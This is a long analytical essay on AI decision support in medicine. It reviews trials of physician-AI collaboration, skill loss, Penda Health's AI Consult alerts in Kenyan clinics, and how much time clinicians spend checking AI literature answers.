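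*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments as its main evidence about human-AI teams. Teams outperformed the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 difficult cases, compared with 15.9 per cent for internists on a subset of them. In another study, a Google system chose appropriate treatment in 90 per cent of 159 simulated visits, compared with 37 per cent for primary care physicians.

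The argument is most convincing for narrow tasks with complete inputs and a clear rule, such as applying the US criteria for halving the apixaban dose. If the patient's weight and creatinine are up to date, a program can count how many of the three criteria she meets. A doctor who repeats the count forty times a day can only agree or make a mistake. Her time would do more good elsewhere, and patients go without the drug while they wait for her signature. Delay can also harm patients, as NOHARM's figure for doing nothing illustrates.

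A hospital that stops having doctors review every answer could still have them audit a sample of cases and look at every unusual one, or have a second model check the first. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues tested using a second model and found that it could reduce potential harm, especially when the models came from different companies, but only if the model that gave the final answer was strong. They also doubt that clinicians can keep up case-by-case review as the volume of AI advice grows. A doctor who signs hundreds of answers a day without time to read them is still accountable for all of them, even though her signature does little for patients.

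The evidence is weaker than the JAMA article's confident tone suggests. Its figures of 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 76 per cent for physicians using GPT-4 come from the first Goh trial. In the second Goh trial, the two groups scored almost the same. According to epocrates, the article's authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but the GPT-4 used in the Goh trials is an older version too. Two of the article's four authors also have money or careers at stake. One is chief executive of a company that runs an AI clinic, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

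### What written cases leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases or simulated patients. Someone has already examined the patient, ordered the first tests and decided which facts to include in the description. Goh and colleagues warned that their diagnosis trial did not support using GPT-4 without a physician, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information and the trial did not test interviewing patients. The NOHARM researchers kept much of the messiness of real consultations but added missing details so that the cases made sense.

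For the hypothetical patient with atrial fibrillation, the missing details might be her current weight and whether she fears a stroke more than a bleed. A written test that supplies both cannot measure a doctor's ability to notice when they are missing.

This reply is less decisive than it was two or three years ago, because AI systems can now take a history themselves. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes systems that question patients in conversation, but adds that a good plan must also account for the patient's preferences and what the local health system can provide. A tool could certainly ask this patient to step on a scale, but it is harder to test with actors whether it would notice that she had misunderstood the question or that her daughter was answering for her.

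Evidence on cost and practicality is mixed. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* cites earlier work in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did. It also cites a study in a real clinic where clinicians' plans were more practical and better value. The JAMA paper cites a different system that made more correct diagnoses while reducing testing costs by roughly 19 per cent.

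Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician who co-wrote NOHARM, objects to the outcomes these studies measure. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he recalls that hospitals have spent decades improving their scores on measurable steps of care, but patients did not always do better. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the written diagnoses and plans but did not affect treatment failure. He wants studies to compare AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together in real care, and to judge them by patients' outcomes. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, was less careful when he asked, in Axios, whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them, since many people might if it were faster and more often right.

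The reply shows that somebody has to establish the facts and find out what the patient wants, mostly before the AI answers, but it doesn't show that doctors should edit the answer. A doctor could be indispensable for that earlier work and still make the recommendation worse by changing it afterwards. In practice, gathering the facts and reviewing the answer are hard to separate, because a doctor who understands the treatment knows which facts to look for. But a hospital that has to ration a doctor's time should probably put time with the patient ahead of time spent rereading the AI's output.

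### Forming a view before asking the AI

A doctor's review of AI advice might work better if she writes down her own plan before reading the tool's answer. If she reads the answer first, she may look only for reasons to agree with it. With her own plan to compare, she can look closely at the points where the two disagree. Her plan may also include a test that the tool left out.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's takes longer, though, and could backfire because people get attached to an answer once they have written it down. That attachment is one proposed explanation for the result of the first Goh trial.

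Everett and colleagues compared two ways of using AI in a randomised trial of diagnosis, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. In one workflow, clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and in the other they gave theirs first. The AI then set out where the two opinions agreed and differed. A control group used conventional resources. In the 2025 preprint, which covered 70 clinicians, average scores were 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when the clinician went first and 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The two workflows did not differ significantly from each other or from the AI alone. Bokov and colleagues likewise report that both workflows beat conventional resources but that neither showed a clear advantage over AI alone.

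Clinicians in this trial who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's first, and if anything scored slightly lower. The results suggest that either order can work when the software openly compares the two opinions. That comparison may explain why these clinicians benefited more than the physicians who used an ordinary chat window in the first Goh trial, but the trials used different systems and cases, and Everett's team did not test the comparison separately.

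Average scores are also a poor guide to what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when an independent view should matter most. CORA's physicians all answered before seeing the tool's choice. When the tool was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers, so answering first evidently does not ensure that doctors keep their answers.

A doctor's first opinion can also influence the AI. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report effects in both directions in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. If a doctor includes a mistaken diagnosis in her question, the AI may return a polished version of it, which she may take for a second opinion. A sensible precaution is to record her plan in the notes and keep it out of the prompt. For the invented patient, she would ask whether to give an anticoagulant and which one, rather than whether 5 mg of apixaban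 is all right.

How the advice is presented may matter as much as when it is given. In a radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw standard AI output scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those without AI (95 per cent confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8). A list of possible diagnoses gave a smaller and equally uncertain gain.

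### Skill loss

Forming a view first might preserve the doctor's ability to do so, even if it doesn't help the current patient. The best-known evidence that routine AI use can erode a clinical skill comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

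In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before they began using AI routinely and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It occurred even though the doctors were experienced.

The study cannot show that the AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI, so the drop could have come from unrelated changes in the patients, the workload or the doctors' attention. Three months is also too short to tell whether doctors had lost skill or had only become less careful. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp might watch the screen less closely when the box is switched off, and recover within weeks.

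Spotting polyps is very different from reading evidence. Colonoscopy depends on fast visual attention that a doctor exercises many times a day. Judging whether a trial applies to a patient is slower, and many doctors did little of it before AI. A doctor who never read the exclusion criteria of the ARISTOTLE trial has no such skill to lose, and might learn something from a tool that mentions them. In both tasks, though, I worry that a doctor who gets used to waiting for the tool to point out problems may stop searching for ones it does not mention.

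Young doctors could be at greater risk, and the Polish study provides little evidence about them. Recently qualified physicians are among the heaviest users of OpenEvidence relative to their numbers, and some may never learn to appraise a paper without it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning residents either to form their own view before opening the tool or to use it freely, then asking both groups a year later to appraise unfamiliar papers without it.

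In the JAMA article, skill loss is one more reason to expect that AI will come to do better alone. It could equally be a reason to have doctors work some cases without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. Which response makes sense depends on the task. If a reliable program counted the apixaban criteria, few patients would suffer because doctors had forgotten how, but patients would suffer if nobody on the ward could tell that the program had used the wrong weight.

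## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care clinics

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its clinicians write their own notes, diagnosis and treatment plan, and a system called AI Consult uses a language model to check each part as they finish it. The clinician then decides whether to change anything. This reverses the usual roles of clinician and AI. Two large studies have tested AI Consult on real patients.

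Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised one-year internship and then see patients on their own. They treat all ages and most kinds of illness, often with no senior colleague to ask.

### How a check works

Clinicians using the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months. Clinicians tended to skip the button when a case looked familiar, so a clinician who was confident but wrong might never ask for advice.

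The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that a check starts whenever the clinician types in and then leaves the field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives what the clinician has entered about the visit so far, without the patient's name. It also receives Penda's standing instructions, which summarise the relevant guidelines, describe the clinics and give examples of problems at each level of severity. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

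Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still override the alert herself. If she changes her entry, the model checks it again.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. Another early design produced a loop in which acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next, half-written entry, which set off another alert.

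The hardest choice was how serious a problem had to be to trigger a red alert. Too many alerts cause alert fatigue, where clinicians start ignoring them all. Penda made missing vital signs a red alert, which guards against one kind of missing patient information. It was more lenient about incomplete histories because, although the early alerts about them were reasonable, acting on them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too drastically. Penda also added the green tick after finding that clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

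### Fewer rated errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the new version. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, across nearly 40,000 visits. The software also ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (95 per cent confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and 12.7 per cent fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3).

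*Time* magazine covered the result, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The reported reductions are relative. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians had to use the tool in about 18 visits to avoid one diagnostic error and in about 14 to avoid one treatment error. Combined with the relative reductions, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from roughly 57 to 49 per cent. The raters therefore still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult.

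The raters often disagreed with one another. The researchers measured their agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On whether a visit contained an error, the raters' kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. Because the raters didn't know who had the tool, random disagreement was more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one, but it makes the error rates uncertain.

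A more serious problem is that the raters judged notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. As in the NOHARM study, some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect what clinicians wrote down rather than what they did. However, the raters also found fewer wrong medications in the AI group, which is harder to attribute to better note-taking.

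Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. Patients' reports may also depend on whether they got the medicine they wanted. Those who received a drug the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3 per cent).

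The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Most of the extra time was in visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to alerts.

### What rollout support changed

In February, clinicians had been trained on the tool but got little further encouragement to use it, and they often left red alerts unresolved. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. At first it was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference. One reason, which staff found by observing the clinics, was that the alerts came too slowly to be useful when many clinicians were using the system at once.

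Penda's engineers made the system faster, and in March its managers began an active campaign. Each clinic had a peer champion who coached colleagues. Training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Penda showed each clinician how her left-in-red rate compared with her colleagues', which surprised many of them. It also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines.

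The left-in-red rate then fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at 40 per cent in the other. The reductions in rated errors also changed:

| Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | First month | After active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
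| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues credit the campaign with much of the improvement. That is plausible, but a rough test based on the overlapping confidence intervals gives p-values of about 0.07 for the change in treatment errors and 0.18 for the change in diagnostic errors, so either change could be due to chance. Faster alerts and another month of practice may also have helped.

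The drop in the left-in-red rate is better evidence that clinicians had started to respond. But once managers reward a low rate, a clinician can achieve it either by treating the patient differently or by adding a sentence to the notes that clears the red alert. The colour of the final treatment alert was related to the rate of treatment errors. Raters found errors in 68.1 per cent of visits that ended red, 54.0 per cent that ended yellow and 33.6 per cent that ended green. For tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

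Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid triggering red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, with no such fall in the other group. This result is more encouraging than that of the Polish colonoscopy study, although Penda did not test how these clinicians performed once they no longer had the tool.

### The randomised trial

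*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial of the same system. The trial ran in all 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and used version 2.0 of AI Consult, still with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system and enrolled 9,691 patients. The trial aimed to reduce the number of patients who had to return with unresolved problems or needed emergency care, according to *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*, a description of the study by its sponsor, PATH.

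The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied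 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group and only 9 per cent of the others.

The trial found no clear effect on patients' health. The estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

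Expert reviewers rated clinicians' notes more highly when the clinicians had AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported better decisions based on these ratings. But the trial's narrower measures of care did not improve. Among patients with a fever, 42 per cent in the AI group and 46 per cent in the other group received correct antibiotic treatment, which could mean no antibiotics. Clinicians with the tool were also no more likely to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. These subgroups were small, but the results suggest that at least part of the rated improvement was in what clinicians wrote rather than in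 the care they gave.

The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics but with a new randomisation, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent up to 11 weeks using AI Consult and learning to avoid its alerts. The researchers also added no incentives to follow the advice. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, without the extra three minutes seen in the first study.

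An average can also hide rare cases in which the tool matters a great deal. In Michigan Public (2026), Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. One such case, or one serious mistake, in several thousand visits would barely affect the trial's result.

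### Ignored alerts and missed errors

Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The experts judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 per cent. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 per cent, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases, which must include many where the clinician followed the advice only in part.

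Clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients' care throughout the trial. A clinician who reads a correct alert about low oxygen and does nothing owes the patient and her employer an explanation. But others may share responsibility when an alert is ignored, as one death in the first study shows. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult issued several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably on screen, and Penda was not recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether she saw them. If she didn't, Penda and its software supplier have to answer for deploying an unreliable alert. The clinician would still have to explain how she responded to the low oxygen reading itself.

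The other death was in the comparison group. A young adult had chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the software generated red alerts, but the clinician could not see them, so she can't be held responsible for not acting on them. Penda had a legitimate reason to test the tool against ordinary care, but an organisation that logs urgent warnings should decide in advance whether anyone will read them in time to act.

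Managers also take on some responsibility when they track how often clinicians ignore alerts. If Penda knows that a clinician leaves red alerts unresolved week after week, it has to find out whether she is careless, short of time or right to distrust the alerts. Some of the distrust is reasonable. One clinician complained that the tool gave her a red alert for prescribing an injection even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

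Responsibility is harder to assign when the system misses an error. In three of the first study's safety reports, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course. These cases involved a child with a misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, a pregnant woman given a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester, and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. The clinicians made these errors and remain accountable for them, as they would without the tool. But a clinician who sees a green tick may stop looking for errors, and raters judged that a third of the treatment plans that ended green still contained one. Penda also accepted some misses when it relaxed the alerts about incomplete histories. That was probably the right choice, but the organisation made it, not the individual clinician. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its scope, so it did not review such choices.

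Sometimes the advice itself is wrong. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 records from the earlier, button-operated version and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 per cent). Clinicians adopted 67 of these at least in part, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Penda's own audit of 99 usable cases had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8 per cent, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of advice. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the second version's advice caused harm, but they relied on 12 safety reports, which are filed only when somebody notices a problem.

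### Whether the results would transfer

OpenAI paid for the first study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and employed several of the paper's authors. The trial was more independent because the Gates Foundation funded it and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. However, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the trial's authors hold Penda stock options.

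Penda is also an unusual place to test such a tool. It had its own electronic record system, regular audits and years of experience with decision support. Rule-based reminders and other quality work had already raised adherence to guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent. Clinics with lower standards might have more to gain from AI Consult, but they might also lack the staff to adjust thresholds and coach clinicians. Physicians with specialists on site might gain less.

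The patients were young, with a median age of about 21 in the first study, and only 1.5 per cent of those in the trial were over 55. Most came with acute problems such as infections, and the first study excluded Penda's programme for chronic high blood pressure. Neither study provides much evidence about patients like the invented 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation.

GPT-4o is now an old model, which Penda chose partly for its speed. A newer model would probably miss fewer errors, but it might achieve little unless clinicians also change how they respond to alerts. The experts judged more than nine in ten red alerts to be sound, yet clinicians fully followed only one in five.

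## Time saved in searching and time spent checking

The first study of AI Consult found that it lengthened the typical visit by about three minutes. But companies that sell literature tools promise faster answers and more time for patients. Whether a doctor saves time depends partly on how long she used to spend searching and partly on how often she checks the tool's answers.

### Questions doctors never look up

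Clinicians left many questions unanswered long before they had AI. In *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014), Del Fiol and colleagues pooled 7,012 questions from 11 studies in which researchers interviewed clinicians after each visit. Clinicians raised 0.57 questions per patient, pursued 51 per cent of them and found answers to 78 per cent of those they pursued. They therefore answered about 40 per cent of their questions. At these rates, a doctor who sees 21 patients in a day has about 12 questions, looks up six and answers five.

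The main reasons for not searching were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed. The review covers studies up to 2011, and the results behind its averages vary widely. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* cites studies in which primary care physicians had from 0.07 to 1.85 questions per patient encounter, and three US studies in which 45 to 70 per cent of questions went unanswered.

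Doctors describe their own habits more favourably when surveyed. In *Unanswered clinical questions*, a survey of specialists and primary care providers, 88 per cent said they often or always pursued answers. The survey and the interviews covered different people, which may explain part of the difference, but clinicians probably also forget many of the questions they don't pursue.

Postponed questions often stay unanswered. *Information‐seeking behaviour of primary care clinicians in Singapore at the point‐of‐care* describes 45 doctors and nurses, eight of whom ended a consultation with a question that had not been answered. All eight meant to look for the answer later, but only four found it.

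A faster tool could save the doctor with 12 questions time on the six searches she already does. She could also use it to look up the six questions she used to skip, which would take time but might help those patients. The rise in queries per OpenEvidence user fits either explanation. Some doctors may also use the new tool alongside their old ones. In *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, a survey of 39 residents at one institution, 23 often used OpenEvidence and 35 often used UpToDate, and residents listed an average of 3.5 resources.

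### Measured times

*Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI* (Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians randomly assigned to use an AI literature tool or to search as usual. Each physician answered four open-ended questions on each of four cases. Specialists who did not know who had used the tool scored the answers for validity. The median score was 2.83 with Arkangel AI and 2.46 without it, a difference of 0.38 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.54). The two groups spent about the same time on each question and made about the same number of searches.

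However, only 71 of the 202 physicians who started the study finished it, so the two groups may no longer have been as similar as randomisation made them at the start. If slow searchers gave up more often when they had no AI, the physicians who remained would make ordinary searching look faster than it is. The advantage in validity also became uncertain after the researchers adjusted for the physicians' backgrounds (odds ratio 2.42, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.82 to 7.16). The preprint had not passed peer review, so it offers only modest evidence that AI improves physicians' answers, and it offers no evidence that they reach them faster.

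In a Welsh hospital, a researcher followed junior doctors through their shifts and timed their searches. *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform* (2025) reports that searches averaged 41 seconds for the ten doctors who used their usual sources, including the hospital intranet, and 88 seconds for the ten who used Medwise.ai, a tool that finds answers in local guidelines. The doctors with Medwise.ai searched less often (3.9 times a shift, compared with 6.7 in the other group) and were no more likely to find what they needed. One of them nevertheless wrote that the tool "saves time and helps you see more patients".

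The tool did not yet use a large language model, and the doctors who tried it were more experienced and near the end of their placement, when they had less to look up. The study is therefore a poor guide to current products, but it shows that users can believe a tool saves time even when an observer timing them finds that they take longer with it.

The largest measured time saving comes from a narrow task. In *Impact of a mobile reference application* (2026), Ziacchi, Datteri and colleagues asked 37 doctors, nurses and technicians in Italy and France technical questions about pacemakers and similar implants, such as whether a patient with a particular device could safely have an MRI scan.

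| Method | Average time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals and web search | 264 seconds | 56.8% |
| ChatGPT | 56 seconds | 80.4% |
| iPacemaker, a curated database | 53 seconds | 95.9% |

ChatGPT saved about three and a half minutes per question compared with searching the manuals, and it was right more often. But its wrong answers sounded as confident as its right ones, so users could find them only by checking. Ziacchi and colleagues note that this reduces the benefit of speed. If each check took as long as searching the manuals, anyone who checked more than about four answers in five would lose time (208 seconds saved ÷ 264 seconds per search). Checking against the database would take about a minute, but the user could have searched it instead of asking ChatGPT. One author works for iPacemaker. Everyone searched the manuals first, so practice may have helped with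 the later methods.

### Claims about time without a clock

Much of the other evidence on speed consists of ratings. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) asked 29 physicians and medical students in Portugal to use an AI assistant for five working days and rate whether it had saved them time. The average rating was 4.27 out of 5. The study did not time searches or include a comparison group, and all nine authors list the product's maker as an affiliation. The number of daily forms filled in also fell, from 27 on the first day to 12 on the fifth.

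*Promise or Precaution* reports that its own authors rated 89 per cent of OpenEvidence's outputs as efficient or mostly efficient. The rating describes how concise the text was, not how long a doctor needed to reach a decision. A registered trial will compare OpenEvidence with ChatGPT, according to Veeva's *Physician response evaluation with contextual insights vs standard engines*, but none of the 56 participants will use ordinary search, so the trial can't measure the time saved over older methods.

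Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*, which advertises UpToDate Expert AI, lists time savings among the benefits but gives no figures. In an earlier article, Wolters Kluwer (2025) described the savings from AI features as 10, 30 or 45 seconds per task, not 5 or 10 minutes. Savings of that size are believable, but they leave very little time to check anything.

### The cost of checking

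Suppose an ordinary search takes a doctor five minutes and the tool takes one, so each answer saves four minutes. Opening the cited sources and reading enough to judge them takes six. If she checks a share r of the answers, her average saving per answer in minutes is:

4 − 6r

If she checks one answer in three, she saves two minutes per answer. She breaks even if she checks two in three, and loses two minutes per answer if she checks them all. If each answer saved only 30 seconds of searching, one six-minute check would use up the time saved on 12 answers.

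This formula assumes that she would otherwise have searched for every answer. If she used to skip half of her 12 questions, she spent 30 minutes a day on the other six. Now she spends 12 minutes getting all 12 answers, plus six minutes for each one she checks.

| Answers checked | Minutes saved if she used to look up all 12 | Minutes saved if she used to look up six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 18 |
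| One in three | 24 | −6 |
| Two in three | 0 | −30 |
| All | −24 | −54 |

In the last column, she checks the sources for one answer in three, or four of the 12, and spends six minutes a day more than she used to. She also gets answers to six questions she would have dropped. Her patients probably benefit from the additional answers and the checking, but a manager who bought the tool to save time would find that it takes more.

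Part of the four minutes saved is time she used to spend reading. In an ordinary search, she would have opened a guideline or a paper to find the answer and might have noticed which patients it covered. If she now reads only the tool's answer, she loses the chance to notice this in the source.

### Targets that count the gross saving

If her clinic assumes that each of 12 answers saves four minutes, it may fill those 48 minutes with three more patients. She has gained only 18 minutes, so she is half an hour behind before she opens any sources. If she checks four answers, she is 54 minutes behind. She can run late, work through lunch or stop checking, and her manager is least likely to notice the last of these.

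A target like this also makes careful work look wasteful. If one answer in 20 contains an error that matters, she will spend two hours checking for each error she catches, even if she catches them all. Nineteen of the 20 checks will change nothing, and the one that prevents a bleed won't appear in the clinic's figures because the bleed never happens.

Peter Bonis of Wolters Kluwer, a vendor of AI tools, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* that clinicians may act on a recommendation without fully considering its context because the tools are so efficient.

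AI-drafted messages to patients offer a rough comparison, because they replace writing with checking. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had three physicians review 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with chronic diseases. The physicians changed only about 8 per cent of the content, yet they rated the time and effort as no better than writing the reports themselves, which usually took at least 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, because physicians who answer for the whole report feel obliged to verify all of it, however good the draft.

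The pilot was tiny and used ratings instead of timing the work. A report about one patient was also easier to check than a literature answer would be, because the supporting charts were on the same page. But Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, found a similar pattern in their review of 32 studies. Clinicians who used generative AI, mostly to write notes, spent less time typing but had new work reviewing and correcting the output. Chan and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so their review is stronger evidence that this extra work exists than of how much there is.

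### Work that timing studies leave out

Studies of search tools usually stop timing when the doctor has an answer, but some of the work comes before or after that. The tool needs facts about the patient. UpToDate Expert AI prompts clinicians to add missing context such as other illnesses, according to Wolters Kluwer, which should make the answers more relevant, but the doctor still has to find those facts. For the invented patient with atrial fibrillation, that may mean weighing her. *Evaluating the impact of clinical librarians on clinical questions during inpatient rounds* did not count "What are this patient's lab results?" as a clinical question, because no literature search could answer it. Such definitions make sense for studying searches, but they leave out work that the answer depends on.

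If the doctor disagrees with the tool, she has to explain why in the notes. Suppose it recommends 5 mg of apixaban and she prescribes 2.5 mg because the patient weighed 58 kg this morning. Recording that might take two minutes, whereas accepting the tool's dose might take one click. When she is running late, the time saved gives her a reason to accept the tool's dose.

An answer can also raise matters the clinician did not ask about, such as a possible drug interaction or a suggested scan. She has to deal with each one or decide that it can wait. Some of these additions will be valuable. The time spent on them may help explain why physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case in the management trial. A clinic that measures only search time would miss both the benefit and the extra work.

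### Checking in proportion to risk

A doctor does not need to check every answer with equal care. She should spend the six minutes checking when a mistake could cause serious harm, when nobody would notice it in time to reverse it, or when the answer changes what she was going to do. The apixaban dose meets all three conditions, because the patient may take the drug for years. These conditions do not usually apply to a question such as whether to take a common antibiotic with food.

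Doctors may have time to check the answers that would change a plan. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, the review of 11 early evaluations, found that the tool often reinforced doctors' decisions rather than changing them. But a doctor who checks only when she disagrees with the tool will miss any mistake they both make.

She also has to recognise a risky answer. About half of the clinicians in *Unanswered clinical questions* reported important questions outside their own expertise, where they are least able to tell which answers are risky. Penda's clinicians tended to skip the advice button when a case looked familiar. A hospital could therefore require a check for every answer on certain topics, such as anticoagulant doses in kidney failure or drugs in pregnancy. A pharmacist could check a random sample of the rest, which would also give the hospital an error rate for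 the version of the tool it uses. Zhang and colleagues recommend tools that support selective verification, but did not test this in their pilot.

Better software could make each check faster. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) evaluates how well language models can support their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations from the cited sources. A program can confirm that the quotation is real, leaving the doctor only a sentence or two to read. If this cut the check to one minute, she could check all 12 answers in her day and still spend six minutes less than she used to. In the CORA experiment, Chanda and colleagues had a model highlight relevant sentences without giving it the tool's chosen answer, so that the highlighting could not favour that answer. Vendors could copy that precaution. Either method could still miss an exclusion criterion elsewhere in the paper.

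Employers would have to protect a modest amount of time for checking. The average OpenEvidence user recently asked 39.5 questions a month. If each check takes six minutes, checking one answer in three would take about 80 minutes a month, and checking them all would take almost four hours. Clinicians need this time while the patient is still there, so an hour set aside on Friday afternoon would not help much. An employer could leave a gap in each clinic session, or pay for a pharmacist to do the harder checks and count those hours as part of the pharmacist's job.

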